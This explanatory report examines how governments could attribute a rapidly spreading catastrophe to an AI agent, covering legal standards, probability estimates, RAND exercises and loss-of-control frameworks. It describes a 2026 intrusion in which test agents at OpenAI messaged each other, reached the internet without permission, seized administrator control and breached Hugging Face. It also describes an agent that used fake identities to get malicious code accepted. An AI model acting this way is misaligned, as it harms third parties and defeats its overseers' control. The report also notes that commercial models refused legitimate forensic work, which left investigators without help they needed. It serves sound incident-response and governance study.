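# Attributing a fast-moving global catastrophe when an AI system may be the cause

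## What does attribution have to establish?

Attribution means establishing what caused an event and who is responsible for it. Fire investigators do this for burnt buildings and intelligence agencies for cyberattacks, often over weeks or months. A disaster that spread across the world within hours would leave governments far less time. They would also have to consider whether the cause was an AI agent, a fairly new kind of system in which an AI model uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself.

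Suppose that electricity fails one morning in parts of four countries. Within the hour water pumps stop, and vehicles that rely on a network connection stall or crash. Governments know that people are dying. They do not know whether the cause is a solar storm, a faulty software update that all the utilities had installed, a military operation or an AI agent. (A crisis exercise at RAND, an American research institute, opened on a similar scene, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe.)

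Nobody has yet traced a global catastrophe to an AI system. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that the real-world harm from three 2026 incidents in AI testing was "negligible; arguably it is zero". The blackout is therefore hypothetical, and any claims about how to investigate it must rely on smaller or older cases.

### Five questions

Governments would want answers to these, roughly in this order:

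1. Was the event natural, an accident or an attack?
2. Did an AI system take part?
3. If so, which model was it, which organisation trained it (the developer), and who set it running (the operator)?
4. Did the operator intend the harm?
5. Is a state answerable for it?

A firm answer to one question can leave the next one open, or settle only part of the question it addresses. The American inquiry into COVID-19 is an example. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reported the agencies' findings in its *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. The agencies broadly agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon and that Chinese officials had no foreknowledge of it. Those findings rule out an attack, but the agencies remained divided over whether the cause was natural or accidental, and all of them considered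 both an infected animal and a laboratory incident plausible.

The first and fourth questions also overlap, because the word "attack" in the first implies an intent that investigators don't examine until the fourth. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests, which may look like sabotage to that company. The first answer may therefore have to stay provisional until someone finds the operator and learns what the agent was for.

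On the second question, the presence of an AI system proves little. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, note that AI turns up in criminal investigations as a tool, a target and a source of evidence. In the blackout, an AI program that balances load on the grid might be the attackers' target. A chatbot's records might show only that a saboteur had asked it about pumps. Investigators should also look for AI that worked as intended. Staeves and colleagues criticise an early definition of AI forensics, as the study of "failures in AI enabled systems", because it leaves out systems that worked well for a criminal.

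Attribution has to establish whether the AI was a cause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, made this the entry condition of a scheme for deciding which incidents need international coordination, and attached a confidence level to the answer. When they tested the scheme on ten incidents, it worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable place in the chain of causes, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign. It struggled with slow harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, where nobody can tell whether the damage from a single conversation would have happened without the AI. A blackout is a sudden event, which is mildly encouraging. But the incidents in the test already had a written record, and investigators don't yet know the chain of causes in the first hours of a real disaster.

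If investigators establish that an AI agent took part, the third question is still hard because different parties hold the evidence. A damaged utility has the network traffic and the commands that reached its machines. The company that hosts the model has logs tying each request to a customer's account, but it cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. Chocron and colleagues call this the attribution gap, and cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent from an OpenAI test. They concede that human hackers create the same gap and that ordinary detective work can close it case by case, but they object that this is slow. A further difficulty is that the developer, the hosting company and the operator may be three different organisations, possibly in three countries.

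The fourth question remains even after the operator has been identified. Chocron and colleagues define unintentional harm by what the operator wanted, regardless of the scale of the damage or whether the operator ends up bearing responsibility. In one of their examples, an agent instructed to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment, which the operator never chose. Logs that prove whose agent it was do not by themselves show whether the operator wanted the harassment or only fewer cancellations.

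### Tool, obedient agent, uncontrolled agent

Much of the confusion over "did AI do it?" comes from running together three roles that an AI system can play.

An AI system can be used as a tool, with a person deciding on each consequential step and the AI writing some code or translating a message. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) compares an AI system used by a criminal to a burglar's crowbar. In the paper's own example, someone alters a delivery drone so that it finds a particular person by itself and drops its load on them. The comparison fits this case less well, because a crowbar cannot find its target.

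That drone is closer to the next role, an AI agent obeying its operator, where the operator sets the aim and the agent works out the means. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this weakens the legal link between the human act and the harm. A computer worm also spreads unaided, but its author is still the cause of the damage because the worm carries out decisions the author wrote into it. An agent makes the decisions that matter itself, using information it gathers along the way. The argument concerns one test in the laws of war, which determines when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. It would not be safe to use it to excuse an operator who wanted a blackout.

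The same paper excludes cases where an AI system persuades or misleads a person into doing the damage, because the person is still the immediate cause.

An agent is uncontrolled if it acts outside its operator's instructions and the operator cannot promptly stop it. Other definitions are stricter. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), reserves "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. The first definition is more practical for attribution because nobody knows on the first day how hard it will be to regain control.

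Gruetzemacher also distinguishes an AI system that deliberately undermines human control from accidental losses of control, such as when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. An accidental loss of control may have no single culprit. Several operators' agents might each have stayed within their instructions but together brought down the grid.

Real cases will not always fit one role. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) treats autonomy (does a human approve the consequential action?) and intent (does anyone aim at the outcome?) as separate axes, which can combine in awkward ways. An agent may faithfully follow a careless instruction and cause harm that nobody intended, even though the operator could have stopped it at any time. Or an agent may read a hostile instruction on a web page and act on it. Investigators who traced that agent to its operator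 would still have to find the culprit, who planted the instruction.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

Governments and lawyers use "attribution" for three activities. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes them. Technical attribution links an event to a system, tool or group using physical or digital evidence. Political attribution is a government's decision to name a culprit, publicly or privately, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution treats conduct as a state's own under international law.

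Technical, political and legal attribution can each happen without the others. Canada officially treats the three as distinct and holds that a state has no duty to publish the grounds for an attribution, according to the collection of positions kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. A laboratory may identify the model behind the blackout while ministers keep quiet for diplomatic reasons. A government may also accuse a rival without having a legal case, but Chen and colleagues stress that the accusation alone cannot justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to a wrong. Countermeasures require a wrongful act that the law attributes to the state.

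The legal rules come from articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as an army's cyber unit, and of private firms that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, even when either exceeds its orders. It is also responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Apart from a few special cases, such as a rebel movement that becomes the government, it is responsible for other private groups only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under the majority view, control means control of the particular operation from start to finish, including the power to stop it, so providing money, tools, shelter and encouragement is not enough.

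Applied to an uncontrolled agent, these rules could give opposite results for identical damage. If a military unit launched the agent, the state might well be responsible for what followed, whether or not the unit had orders. If a private firm with no governmental authority launched it for the state and the agent went beyond the instructions, the state probably would not be responsible unless it later adopted the conduct as its own. The control test would be nearly impossible to meet, because it requires the power to frustrate the operation and nobody can stop an uncontrolled agent. These conclusions are drawn by analogy, since the drafters had people and organisations in mind. Chen and colleagues warn only that automated systems can obscure the human agency on which state responsibility traditionally depends.

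### Likelihood and confidence

An answer to any of the five questions comes with two measures of doubt, likelihood and confidence, which officials and journalists regularly confuse. Likelihood is how probable it is that the answer is true. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives American analysts a fixed vocabulary for it, in which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55% and "likely" 55 to 80%. Confidence is how well supported that judgment is, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's grasp of the subject. The standards forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

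The CIA's view of COVID-19's origin shows why an attribution needs both a likelihood and a level of confidence. In January 2025, the agency judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, but it had low confidence in that judgment and no new intelligence behind it (Fortune, 2025). A headline that reported only the judgment would badly mislead readers.

Confidence levels are imprecise, though. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a 2019 paper that ODNI later released, found that most US agencies agreed on the labels high, moderate and low but disagreed on the criteria. All put the quality of sources first, and some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Confidence is also not fully independent of likelihood. The paper calls it nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and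 then express low confidence in that judgment.

With AI systems, investigators' confidence in their conclusions depends heavily on what they can examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI financial adviser that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine its training data and internals. The firm using it has prompts and logs. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, so its conclusion about the same incident is much less certain. Most governments facing the blackout would start with only the regulator's level of access.

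### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the answer to the second question can change a lot while the answer to a later one stays the same. Before looking at any evidence, an analyst assigns a starting probability to each of four possible explanations for the blackout, leaving out natural causes and criminals' AI agents for simplicity. Investigators then find activity at machine speed, with commands arriving and changing faster than any human team could manage. Using Bayes' rule, the analyst estimates how probable that finding would be under each explanation, multiplies that by the explanation's starting probability, and divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.0365.

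| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of machine-speed activity | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 25% |
| Human attack without AI | 7% | 0.05 | 0.0035 | 10% |
| State-run AI agent | 2% | 0.8 | 0.0160 | 44% |
| Uncontrolled agent | 1% | 0.8 | 0.0080 | 22% |

The probability that an AI agent took part has risen from 3% to about 66%, which is "likely" on ODNI's scale. But the leading explanation, a state-run agent, is still "unlikely" at 44%. An analyst could correctly report both, but a minister who heard only one would understand the situation very differently depending on which one it was.

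Evidence that the catastrophe unfolded at machine speed does not change the two-to-one odds in favor of a state's agent over an uncontrolled one, because that speed is equally probable under both explanations. Collecting more evidence of it would not help. Investigators need evidence that is more probable under one explanation than the other, such as a record of the agent's instructions. A finding four times as probable under an uncontrolled agent would shift the odds to two to one in favor of that explanation.

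The gap also matters in law. Chen and colleagues list four standards of proof used in international courts and tribunals, from evidence that merely raises a presumption up to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The second-lowest is the preponderance of evidence. If that means "more probable than not", the claim that AI took part would pass at 66% and the claim against the state would fail at 44%. No single standard applies everywhere, and the prevailing view is that a state needs stronger proof for a more severe response.

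The 66% is sensitive to the estimate of how often an ordinary accident produces this pattern. The analyst may have set that estimate too low, because protective equipment on a power grid also acts at machine speed. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 brings the probability of an accident back up to 62% and lowers that of AI involvement to 33%, which moves AI involvement from "likely" to "unlikely" with no new observations. An analyst who does not know which estimate is right should report low confidence alongside the 66%, and under ODNI's rule should do so in a separate sentence.

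## What decisions depend on the cause?

Ministers facing the blackout would have to act on rough probabilities like these, because better ones could take days or weeks. Some of their choices would be the same whatever the cause, since hospitals need generator fuel after a solar storm or a cyberattack. Other choices would depend entirely on who or what was responsible, and the most direct evidence about those comes from the RAND exercise that began with a similar scenario.

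### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. There were 50 players, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had only one among its twelve players.

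In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was behind it. After the players gave their advice, the game jumped forward a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

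The main finding comes from the first half, when the culprit was still unknown. The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
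| Uncontrolled agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

The players judged these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for deep cooperation against an agent loose on both countries' networks. If China was not responsible, mobilising would drive away the partner the United States most needed, but cooperating might give China useful information if it was the attacker.

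Knowing that an AI agent took part would not have helped the players much with this choice. An agent run by China and an agent that nobody controls call for opposite policies towards China, even if they do the same damage. So the players wanted a way to find an agent's origin or owner quickly, and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

They also worried that more attacks might follow, and this uncertainty inclined them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This is troubling, because one might hope that officials who did not know the culprit would be more cautious.

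Four two-hour discussions are a small sample, though, and Smith and colleagues mostly report how many runs a point came up in, not how many players agreed with it. Every player had an American role, so the claim that mobilisation and cooperation exclude each other is partly an American guess about how China would react, and no Chinese player was there to dispute it. The script also identified the culprit with certainty after a week, so the exercise could not show how long attribution would really take, or what the players would have done with a 66% probability that AI was involved and low confidence in that figure. And RAND's researchers chose a story about loss of control, so the fact that an uncontrolled agent turned out to be responsible is not evidence of how likely that is.

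### Measures that do not depend on the cause

Since they could not name the culprit, the players looked for no-regret measures, meaning steps worth taking whatever the cause turns out to be. They came up with these:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
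- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

Stronger cyber defences are the best candidate for a measure that helps whether the attacker is a human or an AI. In November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about software that lets attackers run AI agents against many targets. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that, according to CISA, these tools make intrusions faster and more numerous but don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. If so, a utility that repairs a known weakness gains some protection from both kinds of attacker.

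Isolating a data centre is harder to call regret-free. It cuts off everyone who depends on it, possibly including hospitals and banks, and the players themselves asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their emergency measures would do. A measure can be right whatever the cause and still do harm. A sudden effort to secure military command systems also carries a diplomatic risk that the players do not seem to have raised, because a rival might take it as a sign that war was coming.

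A larger problem was that the players doubted whether the government could carry out some of these measures at all. They identified seven capabilities that they lacked:

- a way to shut down particular vulnerable machines, in cooperation with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad
- rapid analysis of AI models and of cyberattacks by them, including whose agent it was and whether the attack was deliberate
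- options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis
- means of attacking an uncontrolled agent (suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons)
- communications that the agent had not compromised
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China about uncontrolled agents

Only one of the seven is mainly about attribution. The other six would be useful even if governments never got faster at finding culprits, which matters when officials decide where to spend money.

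The players were unsure who should do the rapid analysis. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private AI companies, and that the government would need the owners of the affected networks to hand over information. Some suggested a standing partnership with the AI companies. That might well be the fastest arrangement, but a company would have a conflict of interest if its own model were suspected.

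It was also unclear how anyone would shut down machines that the agent already controlled. Some players wanted physical switches built into the machines, and two groups discussed the implications for security and civil rights. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

### Plans for an emergency

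Other exercises suggest that this lack of preparation extends beyond RAND's scenario. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran at a Washington symposium on 8 April 2025. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. They then received signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In this exercise, some players did represent China. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for these events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every possibility.

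The institute ran another exercise that June and concluded that the means of monitoring and responding to AI systems lagged well behind what the systems could do (Institute for Security and Technology, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026). The institute's accounts mention problems the teams struggled with, such as verifying intelligence and choosing a proportionate response, but not what the teams decided. The accounts are therefore good evidence that people felt unprepared, but they cannot confirm RAND's finding that different culprits lead to incompatible responses.

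A plan needs a rule for when to start using it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies did not share a definition of the problem or agree on its warning signs. The study recommended that they agree on both, that developers decide in advance when to escalate an incident and rehearse doing so, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

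The Institute for Security and Technology offered a possible scale in February 2026, with these warning levels:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI systems operating normally |
| 1 | Worrying behaviour, such as deception or resistance to shutdown, only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same behaviour |
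| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, signs of deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, harm at scale, few ways left to contain it |

The institute's first use of the scale on real events shows how much judgment it requires. In August 2026 it assigned Level 2 to a group of incidents from that summer in which AI agents under test had acted against real systems. In one, an agent in a British government test invented fake identities to get malicious code accepted into a software project. The institute found three kinds of worrying behaviour in that case: deception, manipulation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Yet it lists three or more kinds converging in a single case as a mark of Level 4. It may have chosen Level 2 because other marks of Level 4, such as widespread incidents and measurable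 harm, were missing. But the scale's wording is unclear about whether one mark is enough, and a government that had tied emergency powers to Level 4 would have to argue over this during a crisis.

The scale is also better suited to the months before a disaster than to its first hours. Nobody could assign the blackout a level until someone had shown that an AI system was involved.

Gruetzemacher's more specific advice to governments also depends on the cause. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions, prepared in advance, that people can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safe limits. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends that governments instead escalate step by step, with increasingly senior officials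 authorising each step, and keep every restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The reasoning is that an accident tends to stop once someone breaks the connections that sustain it, whereas an intelligent adversary adapts.

The framework sorts incidents into three classes by how much the response must disrupt. Class 0 measures affect a single data centre at most. Class 1 measures might disconnect networks or shut down computing across a region. Class 2 measures shut down essential infrastructure, including power, and could harm billions of people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medicine. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high-confidence verification before Class 2 measures, but concedes that nobody is likely to get it quickly.

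Officials have to know whether an AI system is an adversary before they can choose between circuit breakers and escalation, but Gruetzemacher treats detection and verification as outside the framework's scope. An adversary can be hard to identify. In one of the framework's own categories of accident, AI systems embedded across several kinds of infrastructure begin to reinforce one another's behaviour, and the result resembles a deliberate attack. Mistaking an accident for an attack, or the reverse, might waste a day's work at one data centre at Class 0, but at Class 2 it could itself be a catastrophe.

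Official American guidance so far is mainly for companies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. (NIST is the federal standards institute and the NSA is an intelligence agency. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The agencies advise companies to plan their responses to particular scenarios in writing, automate those responses where possible, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. After an incident, companies should preserve the evidence, verify that containment works before restarting, and notify the government and anyone affected. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also advise executives to be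 personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

Even these practices depend on identifying the cause. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. They do not treat an agent following an instruction planted by an outsider as the primary cause of such an incident. A company may therefore stop an agent long before it knows which kind of incident it has had.

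The agencies tell each company to set its own severity criteria but leave common severity scores to future work, so the shared threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing in 2025 was still missing in October 2026. After NIST consulted more than 400 people in May, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed collecting evidence and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work to be done.

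### The cost of a day's delay

When harm doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *t* hours multiplies it by 2^(*t*/*d*). If the death toll doubled every six hours, a day's delay would multiply it by 16, and the 26 deaths in RAND's scenario would become 416.

The six hours is an invented figure, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Harm doubles every | A day's delay multiplies it by |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 256 |
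| 6 hours | 16 |
| 12 hours | 4 |
| 24 hours | 2 |

Growth like this also can't last. Over the week that passed in RAND's game, a six-hour doubling time would turn 26 deaths into about 7 billion. In practice, an attack would slow down as it ran out of vulnerable machines or as people disconnected them. Some disasters hardly spread at all. If a faulty update has already reached every water utility that uses it, people will suffer for as long as the water is off, but the number of damaged utilities won't double overnight. So the harm from delay depends partly on the cause, which officials don't yet know. But they may be able to measure the growth before they can explain it.

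Acting on a wrong attribution has a cost too, and a simple model allows the two to be compared. Call the harm so far one unit, and suppose it doubles every six hours. Assume that the right response stops the harm at once, that a wrong one leaves it growing and adds *W* units of damage of its own, and that a day's wait reveals the true cause. Waiting then costs 16 units. Acting immediately costs 1 unit if the guess is right, which has probability *q*, and 16 + *W* units if it is wrong. Acting immediately has the lower expected cost when

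*W* < 15*q* / (1 − *q*).

In the blackout example, the leading explanation was a state-run agent, with a probability of 44%, which limits *W* to about 12 units. If 26 people have died so far, acting on that explanation makes sense only if a mistake would cause fewer than about 300 further deaths. Needlessly disconnecting a data centre might meet that condition. Attacking an innocent nuclear power almost certainly would not, even if the probability were 90%, which would raise the limit to about 3,500 deaths.

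In the model, no-regret measures that slow the spread also give officials much less reason to act on a guess about the cause, and more time to improve it. Suppose better defences and a few disconnected networks lengthen the doubling time from six hours to twelve. A day's delay then multiplies the harm by 4, and at 44% the limit on *W* falls from about 12 units to 2.4.

The assumption that a day's wait reveals the cause is generous. If investigators are no wiser after a day, the delay has bought nothing.

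### Acting early or waiting

People who favour early action point out that AI systems work faster than the officials trying to stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that in a severe case there may be too little time after detection to contain the system, and Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period in which a capable system has escaped its operator but still depends on machines that investigators can identify. Closing one data centre might be enough at that stage. Once the system has spread, Gruetzemacher expects the scale of the necessary measures to increase abruptly, since an agent in two or three data centres is probably in many. But investigators also have the least evidence during the early period, before the system spreads.

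The argument for waiting is strongest where an action is drastic and hard to undo. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures because a false positive would do so much damage, although they might be justified if people had already lost the ability to intervene. False alarms of nuclear attack are the best-known cases in which hesitation turned out to be right. Early action may also save less time than it appears to. If officials restore the networks before dealing with an uncontrolled agent, it can start again, so a government that disconnects first still has to find out what it is facing before it can safely reconnect.

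Much of this disagreement disappears when each action is considered separately. Briefly isolating a data centre is reasonable on weak evidence, because its owner can reconnect it and the main harm is a temporary loss of service. Military retaliation needs much stronger evidence. Governments could therefore begin containment before deciding who or what is to blame. The RAND players looked for no-regret measures, which suggests that officials would be willing to try this.

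This approach has two difficulties. Limited measures may not be enough, because a sophisticated agent could have spread to consumer devices that the authorities cannot easily reach. Governments may also make military decisions before they have an attribution. The RAND players feared that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, whoever had caused it, and they wanted ways to deter that. If the United States moved forces as a deterrent, China might easily mistake the move for preparation to retaliate, just when its help against an uncontrolled agent could matter most.

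## How long has tracing real AI incidents taken?

The earlier comparison of acting early with waiting assumed that a day's delay would reveal the cause. We can check that assumption against a series of incidents in 2026. In most of them, an AI agent undergoing a security test broke into computers unrelated to the test, and someone later had to work out what had happened and whose agent it was. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the best documented. Hugging Face and the agents' developer both published their evidence, and outside investigators read the agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning, commands and results.

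### What Hugging Face could see

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent the first two days preparing. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production machines early on Saturday 11 July and spread through several internal systems over the weekend. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents were inside for about three days before the company detected them, and that it had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

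On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company did not know which model the system used or who was running it, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives some idea of how the company recognised the intruder as an AI agent. The intruder had performed many thousands of separate actions from a swarm of short-lived machines, and its software appeared to be built on a framework for running AI agents in security research. Ordinary attack scripts also work fast, so the number of actions would not have been enough by itself, but a script repeats fixed steps and this intruder kept trying something else. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed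 and that new attempts quickly replaced the failed ones. An analysis cited by Mexico Business News describes agents that returned to tasks they had already finished and issued large numbers of incoherent commands, which would be surprising in a skilled human team.

Hugging Face was also lucky to recover some of the agents' logs while expelling them. The logs were on a machine outside both companies that the agents had been working from, and Hugging Face could compare them with its own server records. Most victims could not count on recovering such logs.

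Even with those logs, the company could not identify the model. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an unrestricted open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Both were wrong, because the agents ran on a developer's own models, inside the developer's own test, with safeguards deliberately reduced. The kind of probability table used for the blackout can fail in the same way, since no amount of evidence can raise the probability of an explanation that the analyst left off the list.

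### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack records because there were too many for people to read quickly. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work. The analysis required sending them real attack commands and malicious code in bulk. According to Hugging Face, the providers' safety filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

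Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the passwords and keys in the records inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours, where such work usually takes days. It recommends that others choose and test a model of this kind before they need one, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

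A government could negotiate exemptions from the filters in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security users, but only after the intrusion. The conflict of interest when a company helps to investigate its own model is probably harder to deal with than the filters, because for the first few days nobody knows whose model it is.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI at first wondered whether it was a victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had exposed any of its data, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, working from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.)

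At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws, and began stopping the test at 17:37. The agents took control of more of the network during those five and a half hours. Nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public the next day.

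The server's name had not been enough to establish whose agents they were. An intruder might have hijacked a server at OpenAI, which would have made the company another victim, or might have planted the name as a false flag. OpenAI's records are much better evidence for distinguishing these explanations, because they show that the agents started inside its test. Two stolen credentials and a shared storage account then linked that test to the intrusion. Within a day of comparing their evidence, the two companies had closed the attribution gap that Chocron and colleagues describe.

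But that comparison depended on the alert of 19 July, which the agents set off by attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, OpenAI might have kept thinking of itself as a worried customer for some time.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had held relevant evidence for weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the ExploitGym test and to the messages, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the store, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline and rebuilt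 it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling that incident did not grasp the importance of the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

If a government had telephoned OpenAI's leaders on 12 July to ask whether the company's agents were attacking anyone, the leaders might well have honestly said no. Some staff knew enough to be suspicious, but the leaders apparently did not. This gap in what leaders know seems a more serious obstacle to fast attribution than any shortage of logs. It would be worse in a catastrophe, when several developers would be answering the same question within hours and none would want to be wrong.

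Identifying the exact models took longer than identifying the operator. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and mentioned a more capable, unreleased model. A week later it explained that the second model was a research prototype never meant for release. As Forlini pointed out, the company's wording still did not rule out other models. The August report put the number of models at two and attributed most of the intrusion to the prototype.

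Schneier writes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "this would be an international crisis". Between 16 and 20 July, nothing that Hugging Face had published ruled out a Chinese company as the source. Hardly anyone demanded retaliation during those four days, but the same uncertainty would be much more dangerous after a disaster with thousands of deaths.

### METR's investigation

Almost everything known about what the agents were doing comes from records OpenAI held. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined some of them with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

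The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these they estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had planned only one visit, but it left them with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. After a second visit they pointed out that the data were still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set. OpenAI was willing to help, but it still needed about two and a half weeks to hand over data that the investigators considered reasonably complete.

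The terms of access gave OpenAI considerable control:

- METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public.
- OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred.
- OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week of it.
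- METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000.

METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders investigate, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

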